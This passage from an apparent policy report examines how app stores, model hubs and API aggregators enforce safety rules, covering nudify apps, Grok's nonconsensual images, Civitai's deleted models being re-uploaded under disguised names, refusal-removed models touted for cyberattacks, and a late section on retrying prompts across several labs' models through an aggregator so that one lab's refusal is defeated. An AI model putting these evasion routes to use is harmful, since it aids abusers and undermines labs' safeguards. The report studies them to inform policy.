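Apple may even have gained from its tracking rule. It sells advertisements in App Store search results, and it could still target them with data it had collected itself because its definition of tracking did not cover that data. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported an estimate by the analytics company Branch that 58% of iPhone app downloads that followed a click on an advertisement came from Apple's advertisements, up from 17% a year earlier. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over the way it had introduced the rule. The authority accepted the aim of protecting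 privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate, partly because other companies had to ask users for consent more than once. A store that competes with its app makers may therefore adopt a rule that protects users partly because the rule hurts its rivals.

### Apps that make fake nude images

Apple and Google have had less success with "nudify" apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, usually without that person's consent. Both stores ban them, and the EU has prohibited such systems. The Tech Transparency Project, a US research group, tested apps from both stores three times in 2026, using AI-generated pictures of fictional women. The table combines the group's reports from January (*Broken Promises*), April (*Dangerous by Design*) and October (*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*).

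| Test | What the researchers found | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|
| **January** | 47 apps in the App Store and 55 on Google Play, including 38 in both | Apple reported removing 28; Google removed 31 |
| **April** | 18 of 46 apps in Apple's top search results, and 20 of 49 in Google's | Apple removed 15; Google removed 7 |
| **October** | 135 apps available to test accounts for a 13-year-old | Apple tightened its guidelines; Google suspended apps and restricted search terms |

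The rise to 135 doesn't prove that the problem grew, because the researchers used more search terms in October and tested more results for each. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the tally also included apps that would only add a bikini or lingerie. The group's revenue estimates, $117 million in January and $3.9 billion in October, cover everything the apps earned, though many of the apps also have innocent uses.

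In April the researchers found that both stores promoted these apps by selling advertisements for them and suggesting search terms that led to more of them. By October both stores were blocking searches for "nudify", "undress" and "deepnude", but terms such as "face swap" still worked. Age ratings offered little protection, because both stores base them on what app makers report about their own apps.

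Enforcement changed some apps. In January, DreamFace made a topless video of a test figure. By April, the most it would do was put a woman in a bikini. But in the October tests, apps removed from the stores kept working on phones that had already downloaded them, just as downloaded models keep working after a hub removes them.

The stores responded mostly to outsiders. Apple announced its new guidelines three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment on the October report. Jenna Sherman of the campaign group UltraViolet Action argues in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) that the change meant little because Apple's rules had already banned these apps. She also cites a Wired investigation from early November that found a network of more than 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes. If one group can run hundreds of apps, removing them one at a time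 won't achieve much.

In a statement reported in MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026), Apple replied that it had removed 28 of the apps in the October report before receiving it, and that the tests used older software without its latest parental controls. It blamed bait-and-switch updates for some of the problem. This is plausible for apps that hide their features, but less so for those that appeared under an obvious search term.

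Legal pressure may give the stores a stronger reason to look for these apps themselves. In July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded the removal of eight apps from the App Store and five from Google Play, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). He based the demands partly on a 2025 California law that lets victims sue third parties that help create such images, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their makers' accounts.

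### X and Grok

In January 2026 users of X, Elon Musk's social network, prompted its AI chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both the X app and the separate Grok app until Musk dealt with the problem. They warned that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores were safer than direct downloads (U.S. Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

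Neither store removed either app, but Apple put pressure on the companies behind them. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter of January 30, obtained by NBC News, in which Apple told the senators that it had found both apps in violation of its guidelines and demanded a plan for better moderation. Apple rejected a first update as inadequate. After a second round of submissions, it decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not, and warned that it might remove Grok. It approved a later version.

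Google's role is less clear. Both apps had stayed on Google Play, and neither Google nor the senators had published Google's reply when iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* reported on Apple's letter.

Grok became harder to misuse. Its iPhone and Android apps refused to undress women in uploaded pictures in tests that the Tech Transparency Project published in April. But NBC News had documented dozens of sexualised images that Grok made without consent over about a month, though far fewer than in January, as 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* recounts. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the service. Apple can't take all the credit for the improvement, because regulators in Britain, the EU and California had opened investigations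 at about the same time, and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

Testers in April also reached the same technology through an iPhone app called Uncensored AI, which sent users' pictures to xAI, the lab that makes Grok, and returned a topless image of a test figure. The app's developer said he had no idea that Grok could produce "such extreme content" and tightened the app's settings. Apple had pressed xAI to fix the Grok app, but that did not fix every app built on xAI's models. A safeguard in the model itself, or in xAI's service for developers, could have covered them all.

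### Why large apps get more time

Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen small apps soon after the January report, while X and Grok stayed in both stores. Fees explain part of the difference. WonderSnap, one of the small apps in the report, had earned about $50,000 in total, of which the stores' share was at most $15,000, so a store loses almost nothing by removing an app like that. Removing X would have angered many phone users, most of whom had never used it to undress anyone in an image. X and xAI had also sued Apple in August 2025, alleging that it favoured OpenAI's ChatGPT in the App Store, and removing Grok would have given them another complaint.

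Patience can also get better results with a large company, which has staff who can fix a problem and an audience it doesn't want to lose, so the threat of removal may be enough. Small app makers are harder to influence. Several of the Tech Transparency Project's emails to them bounced, and an app maker that nobody can reach may be able to come back under another name. In U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), the senators asked whether Apple and Google could identify repeat offenders.

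But Apple has removed large apps before. In November 2018 it removed the blogging service Tumblr after child sexual abuse material got past Tumblr's filters, and within weeks Tumblr announced a ban on adult content. In August 2020 it removed Fortnite, one of the world's most popular games, within hours after its maker, Epic Games, added a payment option that avoided Apple's commission. Apple gave up its income from Fortnite, but other app makers would have wanted to avoid the commission too if Apple had let Epic do it. Apple may therefore act fastest when its own revenue is at stake. Fortnite's violation was also easier to prove than Grok's, since anyone could see the new payment button, while Apple had to judge whether Grok's safeguards were good enough.

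### When the App Store has competition

Epic sued Apple on the day Apple removed Fortnite. In 2021 a US judge rejected most of Epic's claims and accepted that Apple's control over distribution benefited security and privacy. But the judge ordered Apple to let apps direct customers to other ways to pay. Apple responded in 2024 by charging a commission of up to 27% on those purchases. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and banned the commission, although an appeals court later left open the possibility of some fee. The case weakened Apple's control of payments in the US without requiring it to allow other app stores.

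The EU went further by requiring Apple to allow alternative app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. The requirement comes from the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms. Apple still checks and signs the apps in these stores, a process it calls notarization. Apple looks for malware, fraud and similar problems, but can't apply all of its own store's content rules.

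In February 2025 one of the new stores, AltStore PAL, listed Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography. Apple, which had always kept such apps out of the App Store, said they put users at risk, especially children, and would damage trust in the iPhone. AltStore pointed out that Apple had notarized the app.

Competition may have loosened Apple's own rules too. In April 2024, a month after it had to comply with the act, Apple began allowing emulators, which run games written for old consoles, in the App Store worldwide. The maker of a popular emulator was then about to open AltStore PAL. But Apple had other reasons to relax its rules, including an antitrust suit the US Department of Justice had filed in March.

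Apple argues that a single, reviewed route protects people who can't judge an app's safety themselves, and that other stores expose them to scams, malware and harmful content. Part of the regulators' answer is in the act, which allows Apple to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the phone and its operating system. Other EU laws cover illegal content in any store. Adults and the store that offers a lawful pornography app can then decide whether they should be able to install it.

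The evidence from Android partly supports Apple's argument, because alternative stores there carried more unwanted apps. But in the EU Apple can still block malware by refusing to sign an app. It has mainly lost the power to impose content rules. Apple's own review also let dozens of nudify apps through, which further weakens its case.

Google is moving in the opposite direction on Android. It checks the identities of app makers on Google Play, and it announced plans to extend these checks in 2026 to those who distribute elsewhere. Under the plan, students and hobbyists who share their apps with only a few devices could skip the full check. Checking identities on every distribution route would leave banned app makers with fewer ways to release their apps, but it would also give Google influence over stores that are supposed to compete with it.

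### Removals for governments

The same control is useful to governments. In 2025 Apple removed 2,045 apps in response to government demands, according to its transparency report. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, up from 12 in 2023. Apple removes an app only in the country that demanded its removal, but most iPhone users there have no other app store.

The three senators said the stores were reluctant to remove X and Grok but had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration officers' activities after pressure from the US Department of Homeland Security. The senators described those apps as lawful. A store that can enforce a safety term across a whole country can also help a government silence its critics, and it may give in to pressure more readily when the app is small and the government is powerful.

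### App stores on the five questions

App stores have much of their leverage because most people carry one phone. App makers often publish for both systems, as the makers of 38 of the nudify apps in the January report did, but a Google Play listing can't reach someone with an iPhone. This makes each store a competitive bottleneck of the kind Armstrong described.

| Question | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
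|---|---|---|
| **Do app makers use only this one?** | Often not, but Google Play can't replace its users | Often not, but the App Store can't replace its users |
| **Can they go direct?** | Through a website, but in most countries not with an ordinary iPhone app | Yes, though Google may warn users or block the app |
| **Is there a comparable route on laxer terms?** | Websites, and other stores in the EU | Websites and other Android stores |
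| **Can it see violations?** | It sees the app at review, but may miss hidden or later features | Much the same |
| **Does someone upstream demand enforcement?** | Mostly governments | Mostly governments |

The answers to the second and third questions explain why the tracking rule worked better than the ban on nudify apps. Meta could not get its iPhone users' advertising identifiers through a website, but a nudify service can offer the same images in a web browser. Removing its app therefore makes the service harder to find but doesn't shut it down.

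App stores compare worst with API aggregators on the fourth question. A store sees an app when its maker submits it, but it usually doesn't see the pictures that users later upload. An aggregator that passes those pictures to a model can check them on the way.

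## Applying the test to model hubs

Like an app store, a model hub can inspect a file before anyone downloads it. But Apple also controls the phones that run apps from its store, while a hub has no control over the computers that run downloaded models. A hub's power comes mostly from deciding which models people can find and how easily they can use them.

### GPT-4chan and the rules that followed

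Visitors to Hugging Face in 2022 could download GPT-4chan or try it in their browser. Gorwa and Veale quote a graduate student who tried the demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Delangue called the training and experiments behind the model "pretty bad and inappropriate". But the changes he first asked for, more warnings and no one-click demo, would have left it available to people with some technical skill. Well-known researchers argued that the model had already caused harm or was very likely to, and Hugging Face staff eventually blocked it completely. The company's terms of service, first published in 2021, let it remove anything it found concerning.

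Some users objected to the decision. One wrote that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale point out that people could use such a tool to research how to detect toxic speech as well as to harass others.

In August 2022 Hugging Face published a content policy with rules for "human" content, such as comments. For "technical" content, such as models, it promised only a public discussion. In June 2023 it replaced that policy with one that banned the same list of content in both categories. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its makers handled it and how people had used it.

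Hugging Face now has several ways to control a model, each with an important limit.

| Tool | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Content rules** | Ban a type of model | Staff have to work out what a model is for |
| **Gated downloads** | Make people accept terms and share contact details first | The uploader runs the gate and may want as many users as possible |
| **Licences** | Bind users to the lab's conditions | The hub can't see what people do with a downloaded model |
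| **Scanning** | Find malware | It doesn't test what a model can do |
| **Removal** | Stop new downloads | Existing copies keep working |

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A model is harder to moderate than a post, which a moderator can read and check against the rules, because a model can produce an enormous range of text or images that mostly nobody has seen. Gorwa and Veale suggest three standards a hub could use: what the uploader intended, what misuse the hub knows about, and what misuse is likely given the model's abilities.

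Suppose someone uploads a face-swapping model and describes it as a tool for film editors. A hub that looks only at the stated purpose would allow it. A hub that bans models after learning of serious misuse would ban it once a victim reported fake nudes made with it. If the hub considers likely misuse, staff may have to run the model and guess how people will use it. Hugging Face's list mixes these standards, banning both content "designed" for certain purposes and content that "harms others".

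A model's stated purpose is the cheapest thing to check but the easiest to fake. If employees paid $30 an hour spent 10 minutes on each of Hugging Face's 3 million models, the review would cost $15 million, a tenth of the company's annualised revenue of about $150 million. Even then, 10 minutes isn't long enough to test a model properly.

Hugging Face hosts public models for free, so it loses almost nothing in fees when it removes one. This makes fρA close to zero in the enforcement condition. Weak enforcement by a hub is therefore more likely to come from the cost of finding banned models and the small share of the harm that falls on the hub. A hub may also fear that strict rules would drive away the people who upload useful models, since its other users come for those models.

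### Models of real people

Much of the sexual material on model hubs comes from small add-on files that teach an image generator to reproduce one person's face or body. In 2023 Civitai already prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context". But moderators reviewed new images from a model only if its uploader had marked it as representing a real person or a minor, which gave someone who wanted to make fake nudes good reason to leave the model unmarked.

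Civitai also began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. In tests described in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML introduce radical new measures to stop abuse*, the filter stopped requests for nude images of Taylor Swift but let through sexual images of other celebrities. OctoML, which supplied computing for Civitai's image generator, ended its business relationship with Civitai.

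In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic cited in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But Civitai had announced the ban in advance, and its users organised an archive on the chat service Discord. Some users shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. By July more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face.

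People uploaded copies of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so searching there for a celebrity wouldn't find them. A separate website let people look up a deleted model by its old name, its old link or its hash, a code calculated from the file's contents. Each result linked to a copy on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could use the same hashes to find exact copies if it had Civitai's list of deleted models, but even a small change to a file gives it a new hash.

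Hugging Face bans nonconsensual sexual content, but it had no rule against models that reproduce a real person's appearance. Some of these models have legitimate uses. Two of the banned models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might use them for satire. But the vast majority depicted female celebrities, and people had used such models on Civitai to make nonconsensual pornography.

Other cases were much easier to judge. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a July 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, described a model explicitly made to produce sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress. The model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. After Transformer sent links to this and other models, Hugging Face removed some of them but left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify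 such content and encouraged people to report it.

Nearly a year later, Hugging Face had removed more of this material, including the model of the actress, but most of the uploaders still had accounts. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) also found a user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including members of Congress and a senior judge. The file names showed that the tools were meant for a model known mainly for pornography, so staff could have recognised the problem without running them.

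Like the app stores, Hugging Face acted mostly when outsiders supplied a list. When a file is removed but the account stays open, somebody has to find the uploader's next file too. Closing the account would at least make the uploader open a new one, though this may take only a new email address. The company also faced little legal pressure over the files, because the US had no explicit ban in force on distributing such tools and the UK had passed one but not yet put it into effect.

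### Tools that run on the hub

A hub has more control over what runs on its own site, such as the small applications that Hugging Face calls Spaces. In an image-editing Space, a visitor uploads a picture, types an instruction and gets back an edited version without downloading a model. Hugging Face can stop this by switching off the Space.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined these tools in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. They used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces. Only 3% had code to check the images or video they produced, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. This method could miss safeguards inside the models, so the researchers also tested nine prominent image-editing models with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven undressed her in response to a simple request.

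Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded users' instructions but returned only an error message. They received 1,081 different submissions in a week. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of these, or roughly 650, were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the picture. Women were the targets in 95% of those requests. Nearly 7% of the sexual submissions involved a minor.

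Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a low estimate for such tools because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. But the figure could be too high, because someone who got an error might have reworded the request and tried again, and each version would count separately. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, the results suggest that fake nudes are a common use of these tools.

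Two days after the report came out, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, notes that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards. The company had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible, and Hassan asked whether it had tried.

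No single filter would fit every Space, because users write the code, but the company doesn't have to filter every prompt to find the worst tools. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a system that sends a test picture to a Space and checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. The paper reports that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used a framework that usually allows automated requests of this kind. The prototype found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures.

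The method misses some abuse, such as fake nudes of celebrities made without an input picture. Its results also depend on where the hub sets the threshold for a matching face. A capable Space may have innocent uses too, so the hub would still have to decide whether to remove it or ask its creator to add a filter. But checking all 55 Spaces by hand would cost less than $300, at 10 minutes each and $30 an hour.

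The legal risk may be growing. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, a police service for reporting illegal online content. In December 2026 the EU began to apply its ban on AI systems that are designed to make nonconsensual intimate images or lack reasonable safeguards against making them.

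It is less clear whom the ban covers when a user builds a Space and Hugging Face runs it. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, stresses that undressing tools don't need to be apps. When Gorwa and Veale examined the EU's AI Act, which contains the ban, it treated hubs as neither developers nor users of AI. They thought a hub might count as a distributor, but that this would conflict with laws that protect websites from liability for user uploads. If regulators hold the hub responsible, λ will rise and checking popular Spaces will become an easy decision.

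### Models with their safeguards removed

Labs train most models to refuse some harmful requests, but other people modify open-weight models to remove this behaviour and upload the results. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026, Transformer) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as modified in this way, about 0.2% of the models on the site. The count relies on uploaders' tags, so it leaves out modified models without them.

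Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or produce malicious code. In early October it took down a model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. But the same person still offered other models without safeguards, and other uploaders still advertised theirs for attacks. One said that in tests a model had produced working ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one of the models.

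Some experts think hubs should do more. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, argues that open-weight models are now almost as good as the best closed ones, which gives anyone access to advanced abilities without safeguards. In September Anthropic tested a recent open-weight model on known flaws in web browsers, and the model wrote a successful attack in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after its safety restrictions were removed.

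Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering the result to everyone. If only a few thousand people have the skill to modify a model, and a hub gives the modified version to millions, the hub has greatly increased the number of people who could misuse it.

Defenders of these models reply that removing refusals doesn't give a model a criminal purpose. The developer of one tool that removes them says it simply makes a model answer questions. Security testers may need a model that will write an attack so they can check whether their own systems would stop it. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

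GitHub, a site for sharing software code, faced a similar dispute in 2021 when it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email software. Hackers were already exploiting the software, but security researchers objected to the removal because they routinely share such code once a fix is available. GitHub first proposed a broad rule against malware that supported active attacks. After consulting users, it adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware. This protected research but left dangerous tools available for people to download and run elsewhere.

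Uploaders can also easily evade Hugging Face's rule about what a model is designed for. If the hub removes only models whose names mention cyberattacks, uploaders can choose different names, much as banned pharmacies disguised themselves as grocery shops to keep taking card payments. A rule based on what a model does in tests would be harder to evade. But it would also remove many models that security testers use, unless the hub could instead restrict those models to people with a good reason to have them.

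Gated downloads could do this in principle. One of the modified models already requires users to accept conditions, but its uploader set up that gate. Someone who wants to distribute an unrestricted model has little reason to turn people away, so a gate for dangerous models would work better if the hub or another independent organisation decided who could download them.

### Licence terms that disappear

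Labs often put safety terms in a model's licence. One family of licences, OpenRAIL, prohibits uses such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Its share of Hugging Face's model repositories rose from 0.5% in September 2022 to nearly 10% four months later. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable-use policies had been gaining share of downloads, mainly displacing licences that allow any use.

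People who modify a model don't always keep these terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were derived from others. As people modified models, licences tended to move from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, which allow almost any use, or "copyleft" ones, which require people to share their changes on the same terms. The study calls this trend counter-intuitive, since anyone adapting a model would normally have to respect the original conditions.

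More terms disappear when developers build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where developers built a model into an application, they released the application under a permissive licence that left out restrictive clauses from the model's licence. Not all of these clauses concern safety, and many developers probably drop them by mistake.

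Licence terms can be lost at each step between the lab and the final product. If a lab bans surveillance in its licence and a quarter of the people at each step leave that term out, only 42% of products would still carry it after three steps. The lab's original conditions may still apply legally to the rest, but the people using those products might never learn about them.

A hub could catch many of these changes with little effort by comparing a modified model's licence with the original's when the uploader names the original. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that covers almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a check can't detect whether anyone obeys the terms, but it could at least make sure that the next developer sees them.

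Hugging Face does act on some licence violations. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they wanted. Staff cited the licence of one of the model's components, which banned "religious and political activities". Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had asked for the removal, but it is unclear whether Chinese officials were behind the request. In 2021 GitHub received a similar request from China about software that imitated Xi's voice, and apparently refused to remove the software worldwide.

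As Gorwa and Veale point out, Hugging Face has no fixed list of licences that it will enforce. Anyone who writes part of a popular model can therefore add a vague condition and later ask the hub to enforce it. That could help a lab prevent dangerous uses, but also help a government suppress satire.

### What Nvidia's purchase could change

In September 2026 Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the hub's annualised revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). The price is about $720 for each of Hugging Face's 18 million users, while annualised revenue is about $8 per user, so Nvidia is evidently paying for more than the hub's current business.

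Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every lab, continue to support competing chips and cloud services, and not require developers to use Nvidia's hardware. He also suggested that Nvidia could help improve the site's safety and its testing of models, but made no specific promise about moderation.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not yet complete. On October 28 Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a "fundamental distribution point for AI" or harm its rivals. Nvidia expected to close the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Neither company commented on the inquiry, which runs alongside a longer investigation into Nvidia's conduct.

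Nvidia's chip business gives it a reason to keep models widely available. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reports that Huang believes open models encourage AI adoption and so increase demand for chips and data centres. Nvidia and Hugging Face also signed a letter urging US policymakers to keep the weights of advanced models accessible. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it had just reported was $96.2 billion, so it took in as much in three and a half hours as Hugging Face does in a year. The hub's effect on chip sales could easily matter more to Nvidia than the hub's own income.

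Suppose people spend $10 million a year on computing for models affected by a new safety rule. Suppose also that Hugging Face earns 1% of that spending and Nvidia earns 30% through chip sales. If the rule leads users to move to another hub, Hugging Face loses $100,000 a year, but Nvidia loses nothing as long as they still use its chips. If they stop using the models altogether, Hugging Face loses the same amount, but Nvidia loses $3 million.

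An independent hub loses the same amount whether a rule ends a use of a model or moves it elsewhere. As a hub's owner, Nvidia would lose much more if the use ended. It would therefore have less reason than an independent owner to fear losing users to a laxer rival, but also less reason to want the rule to work.

This probably makes little difference for nudification tools, which account for a tiny part of the demand for Nvidia's chips and could cause the company serious legal and political trouble. Nvidia can afford more moderators than Hugging Face can, and it has a more valuable reputation. A court could also make it pay more in damages, though the court might hold only its subsidiary liable. These are reasons to expect stricter enforcement of narrow bans on plainly abusive models.

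By contrast, a rule that kept the most capable open-weight models off the hub, or required an identity check to download them, could reduce demand for chips across the industry. Nvidia has already argued against restricting access to such models. It also publishes more open models on Hugging Face than anyone else, so removing a rival's model for safety reasons might look like an attempt to hurt a competitor. With antitrust officials watching, Nvidia may prefer to leave such a model up.

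### What control over discovery is worth

A hub has little leverage over people who already know what they want. They can use several hubs, and once they have a copy of a model they don't need any of them. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, an early undressing program, took it offline, but other people soon put copies on GitHub. GitHub removed them, yet copies were still available there in 2023. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared.

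When a hub removes a model, it mainly affects people who haven't found the model yet. Suppose 1,000 people would use a harmful model over the next year if the hub left it up. The table shows how many would still use it if the hub removed it, depending on how many already have copies and how many of the rest find it elsewhere.

| | Already have a copy | Find it elsewhere | Still use it | Use prevented |
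|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early removal, hard to find elsewhere** | 0 | 200 of 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| **Late removal, hard to find elsewhere** | 400 | 120 of 600 | 520 | 48% |
| **Late removal, easy to find elsewhere** | 400 | 480 of 600 | 880 | 12% |

These numbers are invented, but the evidence helps show which row is most realistic. About a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted were known to be on Hugging Face two months later, which suggests that many became harder to find. But the ban may have prevented less than 90% of their use, because the archivists may have saved the most popular models first, 404 Media could count only the copies it found, and many people had already downloaded models. Civitai's ban also came late, so the second row is probably closer to reality than the first. For models on the archive's index, the third row may be closer still.

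Removing a model quickly matters because a hub can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If 10 people a day download a model, removing it after three days leaves 30 copies in circulation, while removing it after five months leaves about 1,500. The model of the teenage-looking actress had been on the site for about five months when Transformer reported it.

A Space should be closer to the first row even when the hub acts late, since most people who use one never download the model behind it. After it closes, they have to find another service or learn to run the model themselves, and many people who try to undress a classmate's photo in a free browser tool may not bother. A skilled criminal who wants a model for cyberattacks would probably make the effort, so removing that model from a hub may delay the attack by only a few hours.

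## Applying the test to API aggregators

An API aggregator keeps the control that a hub loses when someone downloads a model. Every request passes through its servers, so it can cut off a developer at any time. But it depends on labs for its models and on inference providers for most of its computing, and any of them can refuse to deal with it.

### From key to answer

*OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) reports that one API key gives a developer access to OpenRouter's whole catalogue, advertised as more than 600 models from over 80 providers. OpenRouter first rules out providers that don't meet the developer's conditions, then chooses among the rest by price and reliability, as it did for the writing assistant. It normally forwards the prompt using its own account with the chosen provider and deducts the cost from the developer's credit.

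*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that a developer can, as a privacy condition, limit a request to endpoints with zero data retention. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model, and these endpoints are not supposed to store prompts or answers after processing them. Another setting excludes providers that may store data, but they are allowed by default.

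Some developers use their own account with a provider instead. Hugging Face's routing service, for example, has let developers either supply their own provider key or pay through Hugging Face. If something goes wrong, the lab knows which developer's account to close only if the request came under the developer's own key rather than the aggregator's.

### How a second try can defeat a refusal

Retrying a request on another lab's model after an error can undo the first lab's refusal. Suppose three labs each run a filter that stops 90% of prompts about making weapons, and a developer lists one model from each. If the filters make their mistakes independently, all three will stop only 73% of these prompts, so about 27% will get through, compared with 10% if the developer had used one model. Real filters probably miss many of the same prompts, so 27% may be too high. But a single weak filter can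 raise the share much further. If one of the three stops only 20% of the prompts, at least 80% will get through.

The model itself may still refuse a prompt that gets past the filters. The refusal usually arrives as an ordinary answer, not an error, so it wouldn't trigger OpenRouter's retry. The developer's own software could detect the refusal and try another model.

Bans have a similar weakness. If OpenAI closes a developer's account, the developer can join an aggregator and use the same models through the aggregator's account, unless the two companies share information about banned customers. Even if they do, the developer can use its aggregator key to reach another lab's model.

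An aggregator could treat some refusals as final, so that a prompt one lab had flagged as weapons-related would never go to another. This would annoy some honest customers, since filters also flag prompts from novelists and security testers. The rule would need to apply only to serious categories, or one lab's mistaken refusals would block harmless prompts from reaching every other lab.

### One account for many users

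According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a customer who keeps sending dangerous requests to GPT-5, one of the company's older models, first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

Threatening to close a customer's account over misuse is reasonable for a company with one product, but it doesn't suit an aggregator. If 50 of an aggregator's 100,000 developers are misusing a model, closing the account also cuts off the other 99,950. OpenAI would lose the money those developers spend, so the aggregator may doubt that OpenAI would carry out the threat.

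To avoid this, OpenAI lets its customers attach a safety identifier to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using a hash of the end user's username or email address. OpenAI can then tell users apart, and block one of them, without receiving their names. In June 2026 it added a dashboard that shows customers their blocked requests by identifier, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Aggregators can pass identifiers along too. Vercel's AI Gateway, a rival of OpenRouter, sends them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

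As of August 2026, OpenAI recommended safety identifiers but did not require them. A banned user can get a new hash by using a new email address. If two aggregators calculate hashes differently, they will send different hashes for the same person, so a lab can't tell that someone it blocked on one is now using the other. If they use the same method, the lab can match the hashes, but anyone with a list of email addresses can also hash each one and work out who the users are.

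The identifier also has to refer to the right person. The writing assistant from the first example reaches Claude through OpenRouter, which knows the developer's account but not the developer's customers. If OpenRouter sent an identifier for that account, Anthropic could only block the entire product. To block one abusive customer, Anthropic would need the developer to create a code for each customer and OpenRouter to pass that code on.

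### OpenAI's approval rule

The usage policy that took effect on November 20 requires aggregators to get OpenAI's approval but sets no standard for granting it. OpenAI's announcement a month earlier was more specific. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved services must meet OpenAI's standards for safeguards, investigate and deal with suspected misuse, and coordinate enforcement.

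It isn't clear what coordination involves. EconoTimes describes it as consistent enforcement across an approved company's services. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the rule, takes it to mean that if one aggregator bans a user, the others must too. The second interpretation would do much more to prevent displacement, but it would require aggregators to share lists of banned users and agree on how to identify them.

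There is a good safety argument for these duties. According to Huxiu, OpenAI distinguishes between safeguards in the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, and those around it, such as monitoring and investigations by staff. An aggregator can't remove the model's training, but a shared account makes it much harder for OpenAI to investigate users. The aggregator is best able to do this instead, because it knows which developer sent each request.

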